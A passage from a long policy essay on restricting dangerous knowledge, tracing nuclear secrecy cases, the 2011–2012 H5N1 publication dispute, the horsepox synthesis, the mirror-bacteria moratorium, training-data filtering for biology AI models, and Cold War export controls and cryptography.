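The experiment covered only the design, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had plutonium and suitable factories. Producing the plutonium would have taken several hundred people and most of the money. The physicists were also unusually able. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

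American censors still withhold the list of public works that the physicists read. Anyone can find the individual publications, but the list would show which of them matter, so releasing it would be an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

### How a lawsuit confirmed a magazine article

In 1979 the US government gave away the kind of hint that the Livermore committee had carefully avoided. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from what he said were only unclassified sources, and written an article about it for *The Progressive*. According to LSD.Law's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that it contained restricted data, and the government went to court.

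Judge Robert Warren blocked publication that March. He accepted that blocking it wrongly would seriously infringe the freedom of the press. But he thought that allowing it wrongly "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", a line the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* quotes. When the magazine asked him to lift the order, he answered in a classified opinion, so the defendants could not read it.

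To argue that the article was dangerous, the government had to reveal that it was substantially correct. Because of the lawsuit, a foreign physicist who would otherwise have read only one journalist's theory knew that the United States considered it worth suppressing. The case also prompted scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, to write to a senator identifying published sources for the secret. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. The government gave up its case after another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

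The article probably helped nobody build a hydrogen bomb. In *U.S. v. The Progressive*, Christianson describes it as little more than a general account, without the many technical details a designer would need. Still, the lawsuit gave away more than a policy of never commenting on such articles would have.

### What written plans leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that explicit knowledge of this kind is only part of what a weapons programme needs. The founders of Los Alamos assumed the opposite. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

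Their main evidence is how long other countries took to copy the American bomb. Even with the details Fuchs supplied, Soviet designers took four years to copy the plutonium bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The British took longer still and produced a noticeably different design.

Plutonium production explains part of the Soviet delay, so Pakistan is a better test. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. This seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb. If the reports are right, Pakistan had the plans and enough material, so a lack of skill is a likely reason for the delay.

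Advanced weapons depend even more on experience. Dennis writes that an American laboratory takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. They had large computer models, but the United States ran 10% to 30% of its nuclear tests to check those models rather than a particular weapon. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the models did not replace human judgement.

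This supports the claim that countries could partly "uninvent" modern arsenals by letting the designers retire without successors, but it is weaker evidence about a first bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and they think South Africa did this to some extent. Losing tacit knowledge would therefore protect better against a quick return to large, sophisticated arsenals than against a state that would settle for a few simple bombs.

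### Why most later programmes failed

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that nuclear weapons programmes have been getting slower, the opposite of what would be expected if the technology kept getting easier. All seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by 2012, after an average of about 17 years. Six had failed, and the outcome of Iran's programme was still undecided.

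Hymans thinks bad management is the main reason later nuclear weapons projects did worse than early ones. A weapons project needs many skilled people to cooperate and report problems honestly. Most early projects let scientists run their own work, even under Stalin, but many later ones belonged to dictators who relied on threats and bribes. Money mattered less, since China built a bomb when it was very poor, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed.

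Iraq is a vivid example. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme in the mid-1980s. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team how long it would take to build the first machine. The scientist thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and an expensive part cracked in the first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Libya did even worse. Inspectors who arrived in 2003 found much of the equipment it had bought from Khan still in its packing crates.

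War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* gives a deeper reason for such failures. Dictators like Saddam and Gaddafi weaken state institutions so that nobody can challenge them, which leaves them without an administration able to manage a complicated project.

Hymans's figures cover few countries, and the 17-year average is based on only three. Later programmes also faced restrictions that earlier ones did not. Hymans replies that the treaty's controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. This is only a partial answer, because the United States was already pressing its allies to give up sensitive technology in the 1970s, and a programme that has to hide will probably work more slowly, whoever manages it.

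Hymans also warns that outside attacks can repair a failing programme by giving its scientists a common cause. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. In Hymans's account, Saddam had only vague plans for a weapon until then, and the attack led him to release his best nuclear scientist from house arrest and start a dedicated project.

### Which steps can outsiders manage alone?

Kemp's two years is the time a country needed to develop a simple centrifuge, while Hymans's 17 years runs from the start of a weapons project to the first bomb. Kemp's cases also include well-organised industrial states that never wanted a bomb enough to build one, whereas most of Hymans's later cases are developing countries that did want one. Kemp and Hymans both think Libya's own institutions held it back, and Kemp thinks the same may be true of Iraq.

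Designing a bomb on paper, the step that the Nth Country Experiment tested, seems to be the easiest for outsiders. Making the bomb material takes money and industry, but the skills it requires have become more common. The hardest part is keeping hundreds of specialists working together for years, and export controls do not directly target that ability.

Controls can still delay the least competent governments most. A well-run programme that cannot buy a part will learn to make it, but a badly run one may never manage to. Kemp agrees that technology barriers can add to the internal weaknesses of such governments. The delay is useful if the least competent governments are also the most dangerous, but North Korea shows that an isolated dictatorship can succeed.

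Modern manufacturing reduces the need for some kinds of skill. Dennis points out that companies can now simply buy a particle accelerator. Montgomery doubts that three-dimensional printing will take this much further, even though a digital file can contain the complete shape of a part. Printers are slow and struggle with large components, people must still do much of the preparation and finishing by hand, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave than about conventionally machined ones. A country that already makes advanced weapons is therefore likely to benefit more than a newcomer.

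Montgomery generalises this into an explanation of why earlier waves of technology had small net effects. Before a technology changes anything, a state must get hold of it, put it to use and fit it into the rest of its programme, and many fail at the second or third stage for lack of skill, money or good management. Other countries also respond. Suppliers tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's secret programme, and again after uncovering Khan's network. New tools can also help both sides. AI might speed up the development of centrifuge parts, but it might also help analysts find the plants that make them.

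This is a good reason to doubt predictions that a new machine will soon let everyone build nuclear weapons, but it doesn't justify relaxing controls, because part of the explanation is that governments kept strengthening them. Montgomery's argument also depends on tacit knowledge remaining hard to acquire. His AI examples are mostly about detection, but an AI system that could help an inexperienced engineer diagnose why a machine keeps failing would replace some of the advice that once had to come from an experienced colleague.

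### Laser enrichment and commercial success

A civilian company can signal that a technology is feasible without revealing any secrets, by making a profit from it. Laser enrichment separates uranium with light instead of spinning it, and for decades it seemed commercially unviable. Acton reports that the United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on its own laser programme before a private company, the United States Enrichment Corporation, abandoned it in 1999. The corporation gave up on a rival Australian process, Silex, in 2003. These failures were also a signal, because they gave other countries a reason not to try laser enrichment.

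In 2006 General Electric bought the rights to Silex, and in 2009 its joint venture with Hitachi applied to build a full-scale plant in the United States. The company said the plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. Critics worried that these features would also make a secret copy harder to detect, and that a profitable plant would inspire other governments to develop the process even if the company protected every technical detail. Such a plant would show that the process is worth the money, and not only that it can work in a laboratory.

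An argument for going ahead was that if the United States refused, Silex's Australian owner might take the technology to another country, where the United States would have less influence over how it was protected. Acton thought the balance of risks was not obvious and that assessing it properly would require secret information and difficult political judgements.

The government never assessed the proliferation risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants, said its only role in nonproliferation was to check how the company protected classified information. It left the wider question to the rest of the executive branch, which ignored it. The only assessment by anyone who knew the process in detail came from the company. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The Commission granted the licence in September 2012. More than three years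 later, the company had still not decided whether to build the plant, so it had not yet sent the signal that critics feared.

Acton describes three policies an advanced country can follow with a new nuclear technology. It can develop the technology and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it on conditions, or not develop it and encourage others to do the same. Only the third policy avoids showing that the technology works, and it requires other capable countries to hold back too. The United States has mostly followed this policy for commercial reprocessing since 1976, but Britain, France, Japan and Russia chose to reprocess their fuel anyway.

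## What happened when biologists tried to withhold research?

A country that knows how a nuclear bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build one. Biological weapons need no ingredient that scarce, so restricting know-how matters more. The best-known attempt to do so began in December 2011, when a US advisory board asked two research groups to omit details from their published bird-flu results so that only approved recipients would receive them. Nobody found a workable way to do this, and within four months the board reversed itself. American policy has since concentrated on which experiments to fund, while scientists worried about a more distant danger have asked one another not to create it.

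### Why biology is harder to control

The Australia Group, the supplier group for chemical and biological weapons, controls more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Harris contrasts this with the few materials and technologies that matter for a nuclear bomb. Only 15 countries have enrichment or reprocessing plants, while governments, universities and companies in many countries keep pathogens for medicine, farming and basic research. Most pathogens also exist in nature, and a small sample can be grown into a large one.

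Smallpox is the closest to an exception. Vaccination had wiped out the disease by 1980, and the virus is supposed to exist only in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Guarding those stocks could therefore keep the virus from everyone else, as long as nobody learned to make it from scratch.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Governments later tried and failed to add inspections. Harris notes that American biotechnology and drug companies were among the opponents.

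### Why the board asked for secrecy

By 2011, about 60% of people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Scientists were unsure whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. That year, two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health found that it could. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September and submitted a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

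The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts whose advice is not binding. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions, which would reveal that the experiments were feasible, but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat them. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's reasons. Members thought the world should know that nature might produce such a virus, so that governments could prepare, but they feared that the details would help someone make one deliberately.

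Some people needed the details. Laboratories that test samples from birds, for example, could have used them to spot dangerous changes in the virus, so the government promised to set up secure access for those with a legitimate need. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers suspended the most disputed experiments for 60 days to allow time for discussion.

### Why nobody could build a private channel

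The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva in February to look for a practical solution. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security, then considered who should receive the details, who would decide, how to send them and whether they would stay confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up a system for such restricted sharing soon enough.

The participants also doubted that sharing the missing details only with selected recipients would work. Both groups had used familiar techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. Recipients would be scattered across many countries, and each would be another possible source of leaks. They preferred full publication after a delay for public explanation and a safety review. Some participants were not neutral because they had been directly involved in the research, but their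 practical objections were sound.

A list of approved recipients could also have damaged the system for tracking influenza. Countries where H5N1 circulates send samples abroad through a WHO network, and an agreement of May 2011 promised them a share in the resulting benefits. WHO warned that December that the new research must not undermine this agreement. If the United States had decided who could see the results, the countries that supplied the viruses might have stopped doing so. Members of the Nonproliferation Treaty make a similar complaint about conditions that nuclear suppliers added later.

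American law was another obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information whatever its source, but the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that the government can classify most other information only if it owns, produced or controls it. If officials had held the missing details without classifying them, anyone might have been able to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Classifying the details, where possible, would have shut out most of the foreign health officials who needed them.

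The attempt at secrecy also brought the full papers under American and Dutch export law, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). By agreeing to withhold details, Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption for openly shared basic research. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said the board was left with an all-or-nothing choice.

### How the board reversed itself

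The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It had revised papers, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field, and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the split vote. To the majority, the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone misuse the viruses soon. They expected the data to improve the monitoring of wild viruses and feared that censorship would harm international cooperation. To the six dissenters, Fouchier's virus did appear to have both properties. They also doubted that health agencies could use the data quickly, because existing monitoring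 could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. They added that focusing on a few laboratory mutations might distract the agencies from different ones in nature.

The board's members therefore disagreed about what the paper would enable, as well as how much risk to accept. They agreed unanimously that there was a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive results with a limited group. Nobody had been able to offer this as an option, so the board's change of mind does not show that controlled sharing was a bad idea.

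The decision was still contentious. Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* reported that Michael Osterholm, a board member, had criticised the process in a letter to the National Institutes of Health. The health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. A new charter that month removed the board's authority to review specific experiments of this kind, so the government had less independent advice for the next dispute.

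### A Dutch licence to publish

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law designed for it, so they turned to European export controls, which cover applied research in the life sciences. The government said Fouchier needed a licence before sending the details outside the European Union. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for publishing without one. Fouchier considered defying the rule but eventually applied, and the government granted the licence in late April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

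Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to challenge the principle. A district court sided with the government in 2013. Two years later an appeal court annulled that ruling because Fouchier had already received a licence and so had nothing to appeal against. The appeal court did not decide whether the work was basic research. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) interviews Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped develop a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen pointed out that Fouchier had called the work fundamental in the legal dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines.

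The licence delayed the paper by a few weeks and kept nothing secret. Fouchier might not have needed a licence to publish in a Dutch journal, even though foreign scientists could have read the article online within minutes. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult about such work, but the government rejected the idea in 2014, saying that its own offices had enough expertise.

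Export law is poorly suited to this purpose in the United States too. Two lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, told the National Academies that it does not restrict conversations between Americans within the country, however dangerous the subject, and that researchers can often avoid its restrictions by publishing. Stricter rules might therefore encourage scientists to skip a security review and publish sooner.

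Journals also gave up on partial publication. In 2012 the editors of *Nature* decided as a general policy not to remove key findings from papers or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, argued that other scientists could not check a paper with missing methods and that no university could guarantee to keep what it received secret. In 2015 and 2016 the journal sought technical assessments of the risks posed by six papers and rejected none of them because of those risks. By 2017 no US agency had reported using voluntary redaction to manage a risky project.

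### Two other decisions to publish

In October 2005, six years before the bird-flu dispute, the same board unanimously supported publishing a comparable pair of papers without asking for any cuts. Researchers had worked out the complete gene sequence of the influenza virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and had reconstructed the virus. The board wanted other scientists to be able to check the findings and develop tests, treatments and vaccines. Fauci and Gerberding (2005) gave the government's reasons in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, writing that the techniques were already available to anyone with the will and means, and that the certain benefits far outweighed "any theoretical risks".

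This review had little power over the result. The health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted on it at the last minute, after other officials had endorsed the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* reports that Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said the journal could and would have published the work regardless of what the board decided, because the research was not classified. A colleague's editorial in *Science* had cited the review as a reason for the public to feel reassured.

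David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, led a team that built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from made-to-order DNA. American rules on dual-use research did not cover the project, though an American company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, paid for it in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. According to CIDRAP News' *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, Evans said that advisers in Canada's federal government had approved the work. He revealed the result to WHO's smallpox committee in November 2016 and acknowledged that the same could be done with smallpox. If it were, guarding the two official stocks of smallpox would no longer be enough to prevent others from obtaining the virus.

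At least two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. The journal's review committee of about half a dozen members discussed it by email for a couple of weeks and consulted no outside security experts. Its chair, Grant McFadden, knew Evans well and also sat on the WHO committee. One member saw letters opposing publication only a few days before the paper appeared, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018).

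The committee unanimously agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, because the team had relied on known methods. Evans argued that other scientists did not need a blueprint. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) replies that the team had overcome several new obstacles, and that the United States already had a safer vaccine and no interest in paying for another. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, also thought the paper contained something new, but he would not name it for fear of drawing attention to it, which made the objection hard for outsiders to judge.

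The commercial motive is easier to assess. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a natural sample of horsepox. Evans asked about it in 2014 but did not pursue it for the vaccine because he feared that some old restriction might prevent its sale. The head of Tonix told NPR that he would not have wanted the virus made from scratch if he had known about the sample. He also said the company needed a publication to talk to investors.

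Evans said that "someone had to bite the bullet", while Endy called the experiment "a unilateral act". The case resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one willing team and one willing journal were enough to get the work done and published, whatever others decided. In the model, people act because they misjudge the common good, but here there was also a financial incentive to publish. Group discussion is better at correcting misjudgements than at countering financial incentives.

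### How much protection does skill give?

Critics of the horsepox paper assumed that a published method brings others much closer to a weapon. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of weapons programmes, think this assumption underrates tacit knowledge. Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) extend MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about nuclear weapons to biology. Living material also behaves less predictably than metal, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another.

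Their best evidence is from the Soviet Union, which set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, in the 1980s to produce an anthrax weapon that a military site had already developed. The plant received written procedures and experienced staff but still needed years to make the process work there. A group with only the documents would presumably have done worse.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years without serious police interference. Its attempts to spread biological agents in the early 1990s apparently harmed nobody. It then turned to chemical weapons and killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure of the biological attacks partly to bad organisation, because the cult valued loyalty over competence and kept its teams apart. Besides lacking skill, the cult lacked the right material,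 because the anthrax it released was a harmless strain used for vaccines.

These cases predate modern automation and AI, which can both replace some of the skill that beginners lack. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

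AI models that answer biology questions well may not make beginners better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Only about 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment suggests that lack of skill was still a substantial barrier in 2025. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training.

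### Secrecy without inspections

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, which the treaty banned. In the 1970s it founded Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons behind a front of civilian research. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials did not believe it. No inspectors could check, so these officials could treat ordinary American vaccine research as a cover for weapons work, much as their own was. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, apparently to make the Soviet Union waste money. If so, the deception may have deepened Soviet distrust and encouraged the Soviet weapons programme.

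In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the site but could not prove it, and outside scientists disagreed about the cause until Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged in 1992 that it was military.

Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed for years that the Americans had a similar programme. He changed his mind when he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991, and he left for the United States the following year. One official's change of mind does not show that inspections would have stopped the programme. Soviet military and scientific leaders also had careers and budgets to protect, and some might have wanted the weapons even if they had believed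 the Americans, but secrecy made it much easier for them to argue for the programme.

Secrecy also made the Soviet programme less efficient. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that dividing work between isolated teams kept scientists from learning from one another. Concealment therefore had a mixed effect on the danger, since it gave the Soviets a reason to expand the programme but made each scientist less productive.

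### From reviewing papers to reviewing experiments

After 2012 the US government tried to identify risky projects before they began. Its first policy covered federally funded projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins in one of seven kinds of experiment. It applied to some harmless work but not to dangerous work with unlisted pathogens or toxins. Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 led the government to pause funding for some experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In 2017 it replaced the pause with guidance on reviewing such projects before funding them. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes a broader policy, issued in 2024, that combined the two sets of rules.

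President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy in May 2025, just as it was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until new rules were ready and ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline, which left researchers unsure which research was allowed.

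Reviewing an experiment in advance has a clear advantage over reviewing a finished paper, because there is no result to leak yet and the scientist has not spent years on the work. But reviewers must guess what an experiment will find, and even Fouchier's team was surprised that its experiment worked. Funding rules also don't cover private work, such as the horsepox project. The 2025 order called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, which would probably need new legislation.

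### Agreeing not to build mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things consistently use one form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and it might have no natural predators, so it could threaten people, animals and plants if it escaped.

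In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some had worked towards mirror life themselves. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that they believed nobody was still pursuing mirror bacteria. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026, Glickstein confirms that no one has made them and estimates that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

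Unlike the bird-flu board, the signatories published their evidence of the danger in detail, and they asked scientists to give up the goal of making a mirror bacterium. Publicising a threat can attract someone who wants to exploit it, but a mirror bacterium would endanger its maker too, and the technical barriers remain high. The signatories also gave their warning before any laboratory had a result to publish or any company had a product to sell.

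Other institutions have supported the call. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that WHO published guidance in February 2026 favouring continued work on useful mirror molecules but clear limits on organisms that can reproduce. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund attempts to make mirror organisms.

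The remaining disagreement is about the steps that lead up to a living mirror cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that mirror molecules could lead to better medicines. But some of the same tools could eventually help someone build a mirror bacterium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to government action. It expected regulation of the key enabling technologies to need more discussion. Voluntary restraint is easy while the goal is decades away and nobody profits from it, but it will be harder if most of the steps become routine.

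### Keeping dangerous data out of AI models

Biologists can also leave certain data out of an AI model's training and still release the model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences and released in 2025. The institute excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, and the model then performed poorly on those viruses.

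The protection was only partial, because anyone could download the model and train it further. *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on excluded viruses restored some of the missing ability, including for viruses not in the new data. On one test the retrained model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The recovered ability was modest, but a determined user could get around the exclusion without building a model from scratch.

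Filtering has worked better for models trained on text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, failed more than ten times sooner. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information included with a question, so filtering protects less when a model can search the internet.

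Filtering a model also leaves the data in public databases. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a proposal in the journal *Science*, would therefore restrict access to a small share of biological data, such as measurements that link changes in a virus to how well it spreads, and leave the rest open. Vetted researchers would work with the most sensitive data on secure computers. Someone would still have to decide who qualifies, as in 2012, and foreign laboratories could publish similar data. But researchers could analyze data on a secure computer without downloading it, whereas anyone who received the missing pages of the bird-flu papers could have copied them.

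## Do controls push the excluded to build their own?

A country that cannot import a technology may develop it at home and become a competitor. Critics have raised this objection to export controls since the Cold War, and the histories of cryptography, satellites and chips each partly support it. American limits on encryption exports kept strong products from ordinary foreign users for some years and gave foreign firms a selling point. Strict satellite rules helped European manufacturers, though analysts disagree about how much. Chip controls have left China short of computing power, but they have also given its chipmakers customers who used to prefer American products.

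A ban can delay a country's access to a technology while speeding up its efforts to develop its own. Suppose a country can import a machine today and would take ten years to learn to make one if imports continued. If a ban makes it hurry and it succeeds in six, it has gone without the machine for six years but ended its dependence four years early. The supplier has gained time, but it has lost sales and will lose the power to threaten a cut-off sooner than it otherwise would.

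### How CoCom worked

During the Cold War the Western powers coordinated their bans through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It never had a founding document, so historians disagree about exactly when it began, but its members had agreed on their first lists by 1950. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Evans describes a modest operation in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, where staff reportedly copied papers on a hand-cranked machine until the Pentagon donated a photocopier in 1983.

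CoCom kept one list for arms, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the consent of all the others. The United States alone asked for 1,150 exceptions in 1982 and 3,790 in 1985. It had little trade with the Soviet bloc and generally wanted longer lists, while its allies wanted shorter ones that were easier to enforce and left more room for trade.

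The consent rule depended on every member enforcing it. In 1987 the public learned that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom closed in 1994, and negotiators agreed on its successor in the Dutch town of Wassenaar in December 1995. A former British official told Evans that many of the controls under negotiation were outdated, but the prime minister had ordered an agreement by the end of the week. The Wassenaar Arrangement is not aimed at any particular country, and Russia was a founding member. Members tell one another about some of the sales they refuse, but nobody can veto another member's sale. Wassenaar therefore includes more suppliers than CoCom did but restricts them less. It is also slow. One contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National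 Security Policy* estimates that agreeing on an international control takes two years or more.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Cryptography is a useful test because outsiders reinvented a secret technique, public-key cryptography, without knowing it existed. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need because anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

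James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a different one in 1974. GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 along with a method like Williamson's, and in 1977 three researchers at MIT found one like Cocks's. GCHQ was six years ahead on the idea but only two to four years ahead on the methods. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

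The Americans could not have been reacting to a refusal, because they did not know there was anything to refuse. Reinvention by outsiders therefore does not by itself show that secrecy provoked them. GCHQ also seems to have done little with its lead. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British were thinking about military communications and missed uses obvious to people thinking about business. For example, they did not invent digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Public-key methods and signatures now underlie most common internet security systems, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

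The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified even though they had found it without access to secrets. In 1977 an engineering society, the IEEE, received a letter warning that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms-export law. The writer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, records that the agency's director later denied trying to suppress the work. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would support them.

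The government also imposed secrecy orders on two inventions whose makers had applied for patents. One was an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, who could have faced two years in prison if he described it to anyone but federal agents. The government withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

In 1980 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer proposed, as a compromise, that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. If the NSA asked for changes, authors could appeal to a committee of five or ignore the request. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and objected to two, and the authors settled both cases with the agency.

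The low number of objections may mean that most papers were harmless, or that researchers did not submit the worrying ones. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" would get through. Wallerstein adds that the arrangement suited an unusual field, which had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency with the expertise to judge them.

### Why basic research stayed open

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument. In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, recommended concentrating export controls on design and manufacturing know-how. A country that learns to make an advanced product can produce as many as it likes, instead of having only those it buys. *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990) reports that the Pentagon's list of critical technologies then grew to more than 700 pages, and that scientists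 could not check whether it covered their work because the details were classified. It also reports that officials found military significance in Apple computers and dialysis machines.

The National Academies then asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study how much American science was leaking to the Soviet Union. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel's report, found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet military but that very little had come from universities or open publication. The panel was more concerned about the know-how that a visitor could gain by working on an American project for a long time.

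The Corson Report recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met four conditions:

1. It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
2. It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves methods of production.
3. It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon.
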